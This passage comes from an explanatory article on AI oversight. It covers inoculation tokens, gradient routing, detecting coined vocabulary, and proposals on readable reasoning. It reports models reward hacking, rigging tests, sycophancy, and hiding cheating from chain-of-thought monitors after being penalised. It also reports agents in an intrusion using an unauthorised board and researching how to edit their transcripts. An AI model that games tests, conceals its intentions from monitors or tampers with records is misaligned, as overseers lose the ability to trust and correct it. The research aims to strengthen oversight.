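| Exploiting a scoring rule | 14.7 → 1.6 | 7.5 → 3.4 | 4.0 → 0.0 |
| Writing code that passes only the given test | 75.6 → 29.7 | 80.1 → 73.7 | 80.9 → 10.4 |
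| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 50.3 → 61.5 | not tested | 32.9 → 26.7 |
| Harassment | 25.4 → 50.0 | 24.8 → 54.2 | 26.4 → 40.6 |

The token worked against reward hacking, in which a model exploits a scoring rule. On the coding task, it worked for Qwen and OLMo but made little difference for Gemma, which had nearly always written such code on request even before fine-tuning. Results on this task also depended on the token. Four tokens that the researchers trained the same way for Qwen let through 4% to 14% of the bad behaviour, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick a good one in advance.

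The method failed on sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. When prompted without a label, Qwen agreed with 27% of wrong answers after training with the token, compared with 18% after training with the English label and 30% after training without inoculation. Qwen had learned sycophancy as part of its normal behaviour, so removing the token did not help. The English label for harassment is a direct request to be mean, which Qwen and OLMo often obeyed before any fine-tuning.

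### What the controls show

Unlike an English label, the token has a trained meaning and users cannot type it. To separate the effects of these two differences, Africa and Holmes tested a copied token, which had the embeddings of "thing" and no further training. They also trained the English label on the matched pairs. The table gives averages for sports and financial advice across the three models.

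| | Leakage | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| English label, no training on pairs | 0.126 | 17.9% |
| English label, trained on pairs | 0.123 | 25.7% |
| Copied token, no training on pairs | 0.152 | 2.0% |
| New token, trained on pairs | 0.129 | 1.8% |

Even an untrained token cut the trigger rate from 17.9% to 2.0%, so the large drop on Qwen comes almost entirely from avoiding an English label rather than from the token's learned meaning.

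The training on pairs matters more for other prompts. Typing the ordinary word "thing" into the Qwen model with the copied token raised its danger score to 0.47 above the original model's, almost as high as with the copied token itself. With the trained token, typing "thing" had no such effect. Training also reduced leakage on the coding task, from 17–66% with the copied token to 4–6% with the trained one. On sports and financial advice, the reduction was small and clearly exceeded the variation between training runs in only three of six cases.

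Another control gave the token a random vector of typical length that corresponds to no word. On Qwen, typing a single letter then brought back part of the trait. The model seems to have attached the trait partly to the prompt's one-token form. But on Gemma, the random vector did nearly as well as the trained token on sports advice.

Training the English label on the pairs made it a stronger trigger. The comparison with the token is uneven, because training used over a million parameters for the label and about 10,000 for the token.

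Training a token to have a meaning is not sufficient either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a 120-billion-parameter model a "quarantine" token using 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in the quarantine context. This roughly halved misalignment after harmful fine-tuning, but plain inoculation prompting did at least as well, and prompts similar to those in training brought some of the misalignment back. This may be because the prompts used during harmful fine-tuning contained English as well as the token. When Africa and Holmes added their own token to an English label, the trait stayed attached to the English part. They suggest instead that O'Brien and colleagues' work lacked a step in which fine-tuning ties the trait to the token, but this is less likely because the token was in the prompts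 during harmful fine-tuning.

### Hidden, not deleted

Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the trait without deleting it. When they put the token's embeddings back into a finished model, the dangerous advice returned.

They also examined why ordinary text does not have the same effect. They compared the model's internal numbers after the token with those after about 1,040 typed prompts, and measured

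isolation = distance from the token to the nearest typed prompt / typical distance between neighbouring typed prompts

An isolation of 1 would mean that the token is about as close to typed text as typed prompts are to each other. In 12 training runs on sports and financial advice, the token's isolation was between 2.7 and 24.1. At least 95% of typed prompts, measured the same way, scored 2.1 or lower. On Gemma and OLMo, this gap between the token and typed prompts appeared only after the harmful fine-tuning. The sample of prompts is too small to rule out that some text would reach the token's position. Isolation also does not guarantee success, since the token for sycophancy was isolated but failed.

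The token's meaning is hard to put into words. Asked for synonyms of the sports token, Qwen gave words including "risky" and "careless", but Gemma's included "understand" and OLMo's included "entity". Prompting with these synonyms barely brought the trait back, so they would fail a plug-in evaluation. Before fine-tuning, the token raised the likelihood of reckless answers relative to safe ones only two- to fivefold on Qwen, and not at all on Gemma. The English label raised it at least fiftyfold. These results fit poorly with the idea that a label works by bringing out the trait before fine-tuning. The token may work instead because the clean examples let the model learn to be reckless only when the token is present.

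Hiding a behaviour can be useful if a developer wants to keep an ability, such as knowledge of cyberattacks, for trusted users. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which a model uses hazardous knowledge only after a marker that the developer's software can insert but users cannot include in their messages.

### Deleting the behaviour with gradient routing

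Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) is meant to remove the behaviour itself. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two sets of parameters to a model, the first to keep and the second to discard. Training on examples that a monitor flags as bad changes only the second set, while training on other examples changes both. The developer deletes the second set before release.

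This can work even if the monitor misses some bad behaviour. In one test, a model could cheat at arithmetic puzzles in several ways, but the monitor recognised only one. When the researchers penalised that kind of cheating, the model switched to another and used it in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, the model kept using the kind the monitor recognised, and deleting the extra parameters removed nearly all the cheating.

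In Africa and Holmes's comparison, gradient routing leaked less than the token in 11 of 12 cases on the main tasks. But on sports advice, Gemma kept the historical background in only 13% of its answers with gradient routing, compared with 89% with the token. The harmful examples also contained this desired trait, so deleting what the model had learned from them removed some of the trait too. OLMo, however, kept the background more often with gradient routing (76%) than with the token (49%). The comparison does not test gradient routing's main strength, because the researchers flagged every harmful example.

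The difference between hiding and deleting was clearest under stronger probing. None of 21 hand-written prompts raised the average danger score much on sports or financial advice, although one made believable dangerous advice considerably more common on Gemma. Africa and Holmes then used access to the models' parameters to search for prompts automatically. The table shows the highest share of believable dangerous answers that any of these prompts produced.

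| | English label | Token | Gradient routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sports | 22% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen, finance | 69% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemma, sports | 78% | 71% | 2% |
| Gemma, finance | 61% | 53% | 0% |
| OLMo, sports | 75% | 42% | 2% |
| OLMo, finance | 50% | 25% | 1% |

The successful prompts asked for bad advice more directly, and the fine-tuned models could still write it. These prompts did not bring the model's internal numbers close to those for the token. Africa and Holmes did not test an ordinary classifier, but they expect one would catch these prompts because the prompts look very irregular or openly ask for bad advice.

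## What oversight of coined vocabulary would require

Africa and Holmes knew which token they had added to a model and what they wanted it to mean. Someone overseeing a model in use usually knows neither, so they have to notice that a word is new or has changed, find out what it means, test whether it conveys approval or disapproval, record where it came from, and repeat all this when the model changes. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly separately and for other purposes.

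### Noticing new words and new senses

A program can easily find new spellings by listing every string in a model's output that does not occur in a baseline, such as older text or the output of an earlier checkpoint. That list will not include familiar words used in new senses, so the program also has to compare each word's contexts in the output with its contexts in the baseline.

Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, did this for Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. They trained word2vec on eight weeks of posts, then continued training a separate copy on each week's posts. For each word, they calculated

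drift = 1 − cos(*v*ₜ, *v*ₜ₊₁)

where *v*ₜ is the word's vector in one week and *v*ₜ₊₁ its vector in the next. If "scoreboard" had the vector (4, 3) one week and (3, 4) the next, the cosine would be 24/25 = 0.96 and the drift 0.04.

The average week-to-week drift was 0.226 on Moltbook and 0.120 on Reddit. On PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board, the average month-to-month drift was 0.111. Differences in topic do not explain the gap between Moltbook and Reddit, because each of eight Reddit forums, including forums about AI and cryptocurrency, drifted less than Moltbook.

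These averages show which community's vocabulary is less stable, but they are a poor guide to which words to examine. Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement with a method that compares individual uses of a word. It ranked the three platforms in the same order, but the two methods' scores for individual words correlated at only about 0.1 on both Moltbook and Reddit. The word-level comparison covered only the 500 words that had drifted most, which tends to lower a correlation. Even so, an overseer who checked the top-ranked words from one method would probably miss many of the top-ranked words from the other. The overseer would also have to read the sentences containing a word to know whether it had a new sense.

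Comparing checkpoints of one model on the same prompts removes differences in topic, but the comparison still took extensive manual review for "watchers".

### Recovering the meaning

The overseer can ask the model what a word means, then test the answer by substituting it for the word, a method called plug-in evaluation. The timing of the question matters. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", right after an answer, with the original reasoning still in the prompt. A monitor, a second model that looks for signs of misbehaviour, could then better predict the first model's behaviour. The improvement was smaller when the monitor received only the follow-up reply, without the reasoning behind it.

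Those questions were about conduct rather than vocabulary, but the result suggests asking the model "What did you mean by that word?" in the same session and reading its reasoning as well as its reply. In a new conversation, the model may give only the word's dictionary meaning.

A group of agents can also share a meaning that a new copy of the same model doesn't know. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a game in which groups of ten agents had to name six objects with no distinguishing features. The agents used words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time. Agents from different groups did so only 16% of the time, even after the researchers matched the groups' objects to maximise agreement. An overseer who asked a new copy what "red"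 meant would get a correct English definition that did not apply to the game.

Baronchelli recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions. In one simulated town, agents called a claim a "clean null" if they had tested it properly and found no effect. One agent then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. The phrase is easy to understand, but its exact meaning depends on the tool's criteria for a proper test, so an overseer would have to examine the tool.

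An agent's response to a word can also fit several meanings of that word. During the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. Some wrote HOLD to try to pause actions involving shared infrastructure. If the other agents stopped, an observer couldn't tell whether they had read the word as a request, a warning or an order.

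### Swapping the word for a paraphrase

A definition can correctly describe what a word refers to but leave out the disapproval it conveys. To test for this, the overseer can write several short texts using the coined word, make a second version of each with a neutral paraphrase in its place, and have the model judge the person or thing described in both versions. Since the rest of the text stays the same, any consistent difference in the judgements comes from the replacement.

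Suppose a company's chatbot has picked up the word "brindling" from office messages, where it means reusing parts of an old report in a new one. The overseer asks the chatbot to rate an employee's work from 0 to 10, based on four texts. Each text has three versions, including one that uses "brindling" and one that uses "morling", a made-up word the chatbot has never seen. The "morling" version is included because an unfamiliar word might lower the rating by itself. Both of these versions begin by giving their word the same definition. The scores in the table are invented.

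| Text | "brindling" | "morling" | "reusing parts of an old report" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance review | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Email to a client | 5.9 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Newsletter | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Training manual | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Average | 5.9 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

"Brindling" scores 1.1 points lower than the paraphrase. "Morling" scores 0.2 points lower, which is the effect of using an unfamiliar word with a definition. The rest is the attitude the chatbot has learned:

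learned attitude = 5.9 − 6.8 = −0.9

The overseer should also look at each text separately, because the difference between the two words is 0.5 points in the training manual but 1.4 in the performance review, where it could affect someone's pay.

The test also works for words that refer to something bad. If a "fendle" is someone who takes credit for a colleague's work, the paraphrase will lower the rating too, so the difference between the two ratings will reflect only what the word adds.

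The main weakness is that the paraphrase may not be neutral. "Copying an old report" suggests laziness, while "building on an old report" suggests good sense, so people should first rate several possible paraphrases for neutrality. Some words may have no neutral paraphrase. The overseer also needs several made-up words, since "morling" may have associations of its own. The chatbot itself has to do the judging, because a different model may never have learned the word. But the chatbot may rate people more carefully in a test than in ordinary work.

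The evidence for this test is indirect. People's ratings of "plurk" changed with the passages they had read, but a language model's ratings may not reflect a learned attitude even when that attitude affects what the model writes.

### When most alarms are false

False alarms are as much of a problem here as in detecting coded language. Suppose 2,000 messages contain coined words, and in 20 of them the word is loaded, meaning it conveys hidden approval or disapproval. A check that catches 90% of the loaded messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 18 loaded messages and 99 that are not loaded.

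| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not loaded | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

The share of flagged messages that really are loaded is

18 / 117 = 15%

For half the alarms to be right, the rate of false alarms would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%. Adding a second check on the 117 flagged messages would be easier. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 16 loaded messages and 5 harmless ones would remain, and 77% of the alarms would be right. But two checks that used the same flawed paraphrase would make the same mistakes, so the second should work differently, for example by having a person read the messages.

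The overseer can also save work by investigating words instead of messages. If the 117 messages contain only 12 different coined words, 12 investigations may be enough, although a word can be loaded in one context and neutral in another.

### Recording where a word came from

An overseer should record who introduced a word, where and when they did so, and how they defined it, because later uses are often copies and reveal less about the word's origin. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) studied 1,201 usernames that AI agents had chosen on a wiki. The agents built the names from pieces such as "Scout" and "Helper", and 94% of the pieces had appeared in an earlier name. Agents copied mainly from the last thirty names. If 20% of those contained "Scout", about 20% of new names did too.

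The popularity of "Scout" is therefore weak evidence of why any one agent chose it. But usernames have no definitions, so ordinary words may spread differently.

Dates can also help to correct a mistaken account of how a word spread, as with Copilot's first answer about bixonimania.

Some words have no clear origin to record. "Watchers", for example, was already an English word, and its new sense gradually became more common. Agents may also interfere with the record. According to Baronchelli, a Microsoft report notes that agents in the Hugging Face intrusion researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts. The overseer should therefore keep the record where the agents cannot change it.

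### Repeating the checks

A training run can change what a word means to a model, so the overseer has to repeat the checks after each one. General tests of a model's reasoning cannot replace these checks. OpenAI found no material decline in how well monitors could predict its models' behaviour from their reasoning during two large reinforcement learning runs, but such an average could stay the same while a single word changed its meaning.

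Average monitorability can also fall in a later model. Redwood Research notes that the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, for unclear reasons.

Agents' use of words can change without any training, as it did on Moltbook, where conversations do not update the models behind the agents. The amount of drift there in one week was only weakly related to the amount in the next. For groups of agents, the overseer would therefore need to check regularly between training runs, and should see whether an apparent change lasts.

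### Why developers should not simply penalise odd wording

A developer who found odd words in a model's reasoning could lower the model's score whenever it used them. But this would reward the model for dropping the words, whether or not it changed its behaviour.

The same problem arises with any penalty on what a model writes in its reasoning. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 5 points and a successful cheat earns 10. A monitor deducts 6 points if the reasoning mentions cheating. Open cheating now earns 4 points, less than honest work, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 10. Training will favour silent cheating if the model happens to try it.

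OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which this happened. A reasoning model had to make software tests pass, and sometimes it rigged the tests instead of fixing the program. GPT-4o read its reasoning, and the researchers lowered the model's score whenever GPT-4o flagged an intention to cheat. The model then cheated less than one trained without the penalty and solved more tasks honestly, but GPT-4o missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

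The monitor in this experiment could read only the reasoning, and might have caught more if it had also checked the model's changes to the software. OpenAI found that light pressure on the reasoning could improve a model, but warned that it is hard to tell when the model starts hiding its intentions. OpenAI advises developers not to apply strong pressure. If users need a cleaner version of the reasoning, a separate model can summarise it.

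Google applied such a penalty by accident when one meant for taking shortcuts also affected what a model wrote in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

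The 61% is a fall in the discussion of shortcuts, not in the shortcuts themselves. Features of solutions that are typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, 100 shortcuts at the start would become 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

An overseer who searched only for the usual terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

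Penalizing odd words could also make a model harder to oversee. A model that stopped calling its overseers "watchers" might go on thinking about them under another name, or leave them out of its reasoning. Overseers would then lose a word that, once they understood it, showed them when the model thought someone was checking its work. Developers can still require plain language in the model's messages to users.

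### Rewarding informative reasoning

Not all training on reasoning has to work against the overseer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about what the model does next. For each prompt, they sample several pairs of reasoning and output. The reward for a pair is

reward = (1/*n*) × log [*p*(output | its own reasoning) / average *p*(output | each sampled reasoning)]

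where *n* is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 after three other samples. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3) = 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be 0.

A model could also earn this reward with a private code, such as writing "blue" in its reasoning whenever it was about to cheat. The researchers therefore limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving old words new meanings.

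They tested the method on a small model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. Before the new training, the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterward it caught 37.4%, and its false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on changed meanings, it caught 54.5% but raised false alarms on 20.1% of honest answers.

The monitor still missed most of the cheating, and the researchers did not check whether any particular word had changed its meaning. The limit also uses the model from before this training as its standard, so if "watchers" already had a new sense by then, the training would tend to preserve it.

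### Rules and proposals on readable language

Current proposals mostly concern neuralese, in which models reason or communicate by passing lists of numbers instead of text. The debate became more urgent in September 2026. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, OpenAI's Astra uses a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning without writing it down. Astra reportedly makes limited use of it, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that preserving the ability to monitor reasoning was a core goal. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that laws might be needed to prevent a "race to the bottom".

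The clearest rule is in Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which prohibits its models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems, as Scribner (2026) reports in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*. The argument for a ban is that people can't oversee what they can't read, but a ban could also make agents slower and less accurate. Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents using text, and were up to 14.6% more accurate. If only one company follows such a rule, it may fall behind its competitors.

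The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, is less strict. It advises developers to prefer, all else equal, designs that need written reasoning for long problems, until there are other ways to get similar insight into a model. This leaves companies free to adapt, but gives them little guidance when a less readable design performs better.

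The Forum does not recommend publishing models' internal reasoning, because public pressure might lead companies to clean it up. The results from OpenAI and Google make that concern reasonable. But if the reasoning stays private, outsiders would have little chance of noticing a word like "watchers".

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies regularly report to outsiders how much reasoning their models can do without writing it down, and whether their agents exchange anything other than text. Independent experts would verify the reports, which would also cover unreleased models. The companies would have to reveal some trade secrets, which Redwood considers justified.

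For these reports, Redwood Research proposes a measure of how many computing steps a model can take in a row without passing through text. For a standard model, it is roughly

depth = layers × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *c* + 17)

where *d* is the length of the model's internal lists of numbers and *c* is the number of tokens it can read at once. For Llama 2-7B, with 32 layers and 4,096 for both *d* and *c*, the depth is 32 × (48 + 12 + 17) = 2,464. If the model passed internal numbers from one step to the next for 1,000 steps without writing text, the depth would be about 1,000 times greater. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, so the measure clearly separates these designs.

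A company can easily calculate the measure before training starts. But it counts reasoning as text if the tokens got their meanings from pretraining, even if later training makes the wording unreadable. A model that used "watchers" in a new sense would have the same depth as one that used it in the ordinary sense. The measure does exclude most new tokens that have no meaning people can understand.

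One participant in the discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* would combine a design rule with a commitment to keep reasoning monitorable. They would rather companies publish their results than aim for a passing score, because they expect a passing score to encourage gaming.

None of these rules and proposals addresses coined words in ordinary text. Baronchelli points out that the term "neuralese" does not usually cover readable words whose meanings agents have settled among themselves. Even if Microsoft banned every exchange of numbers, its agents could still give "red" a private meaning. A rule against coined words would be too broad, but companies could also use the reports that Redwood proposes to list unexplained words and words whose meanings have changed.

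### Vetting fine-tuning data

Developers also need to check fine-tuning text for coined words, because a model can learn a word permanently from it. Existing documents describe data vetting only in general terms. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, mentions "vetted" training data and filtering for safety and quality, but describes no check for new words or new senses.

Such a check is practical because the developer already has the text, can easily list its unfamiliar words, and can remove a loaded passage before the model learns from it.

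A check for unfamiliar words would miss familiar words used in new senses, and the attitude a word conveys may not be clear from any single passage. Discarding every text with an unfamiliar word would also remove many reports on new drugs and conversations among teenagers, and the model would understand those subjects and people less well. Flagging each unfamiliar word and grouping its uses would be better, because a reviewer could then look for a pattern across them.

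### The cost to people who coin words

Even a check with the same error rate for every coined word will wrongly flag people more often if they use more coined words. Suppose the 2,000 messages in the earlier example come from a site with 20,000 messages, and one community writes 10% of the site's messages but 40% of the harmless ones with coined words. That community receives about 40 of the 99 false alarms, which affect 2% of its messages, while the other 59 affect about 0.3% of everyone else's. Members of the community are about six times as likely to have a harmless message flagged, and the gap would be wider if the check also made more mistakes with their slang.

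The consequences of an alarm depend on how the site responds. If it deletes flagged messages, the community loses harmless conversations, perhaps including some where people use coded language for safety. Much less is lost if a reviewer only looks up the word, especially if someone from the community can explain it. The reviewer can then record the answer so that the same word does not raise another alarm.

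Records of a word's origin can also compromise people's privacy. Knowing which model or agent introduced a word helps an overseer find the cause of a problem, but for a word that people coined, recording the date and type of source without names will often be enough.

Scientists, who regularly name new substances and effects, would also lose something if models had to avoid new words. A phrase such as "clean null" can save a long explanation, and Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words to understand AI systems. Requiring models to define each new word where it first appears would preserve most of these benefits.

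The attitude that a swap test detects may also be the model's own prejudice. A minority community may use a word proudly while most of the model's training text uses it with contempt, as newspapers once did with "suffragette". In that case, a low score would be a reason to correct the model rather than discourage the word.
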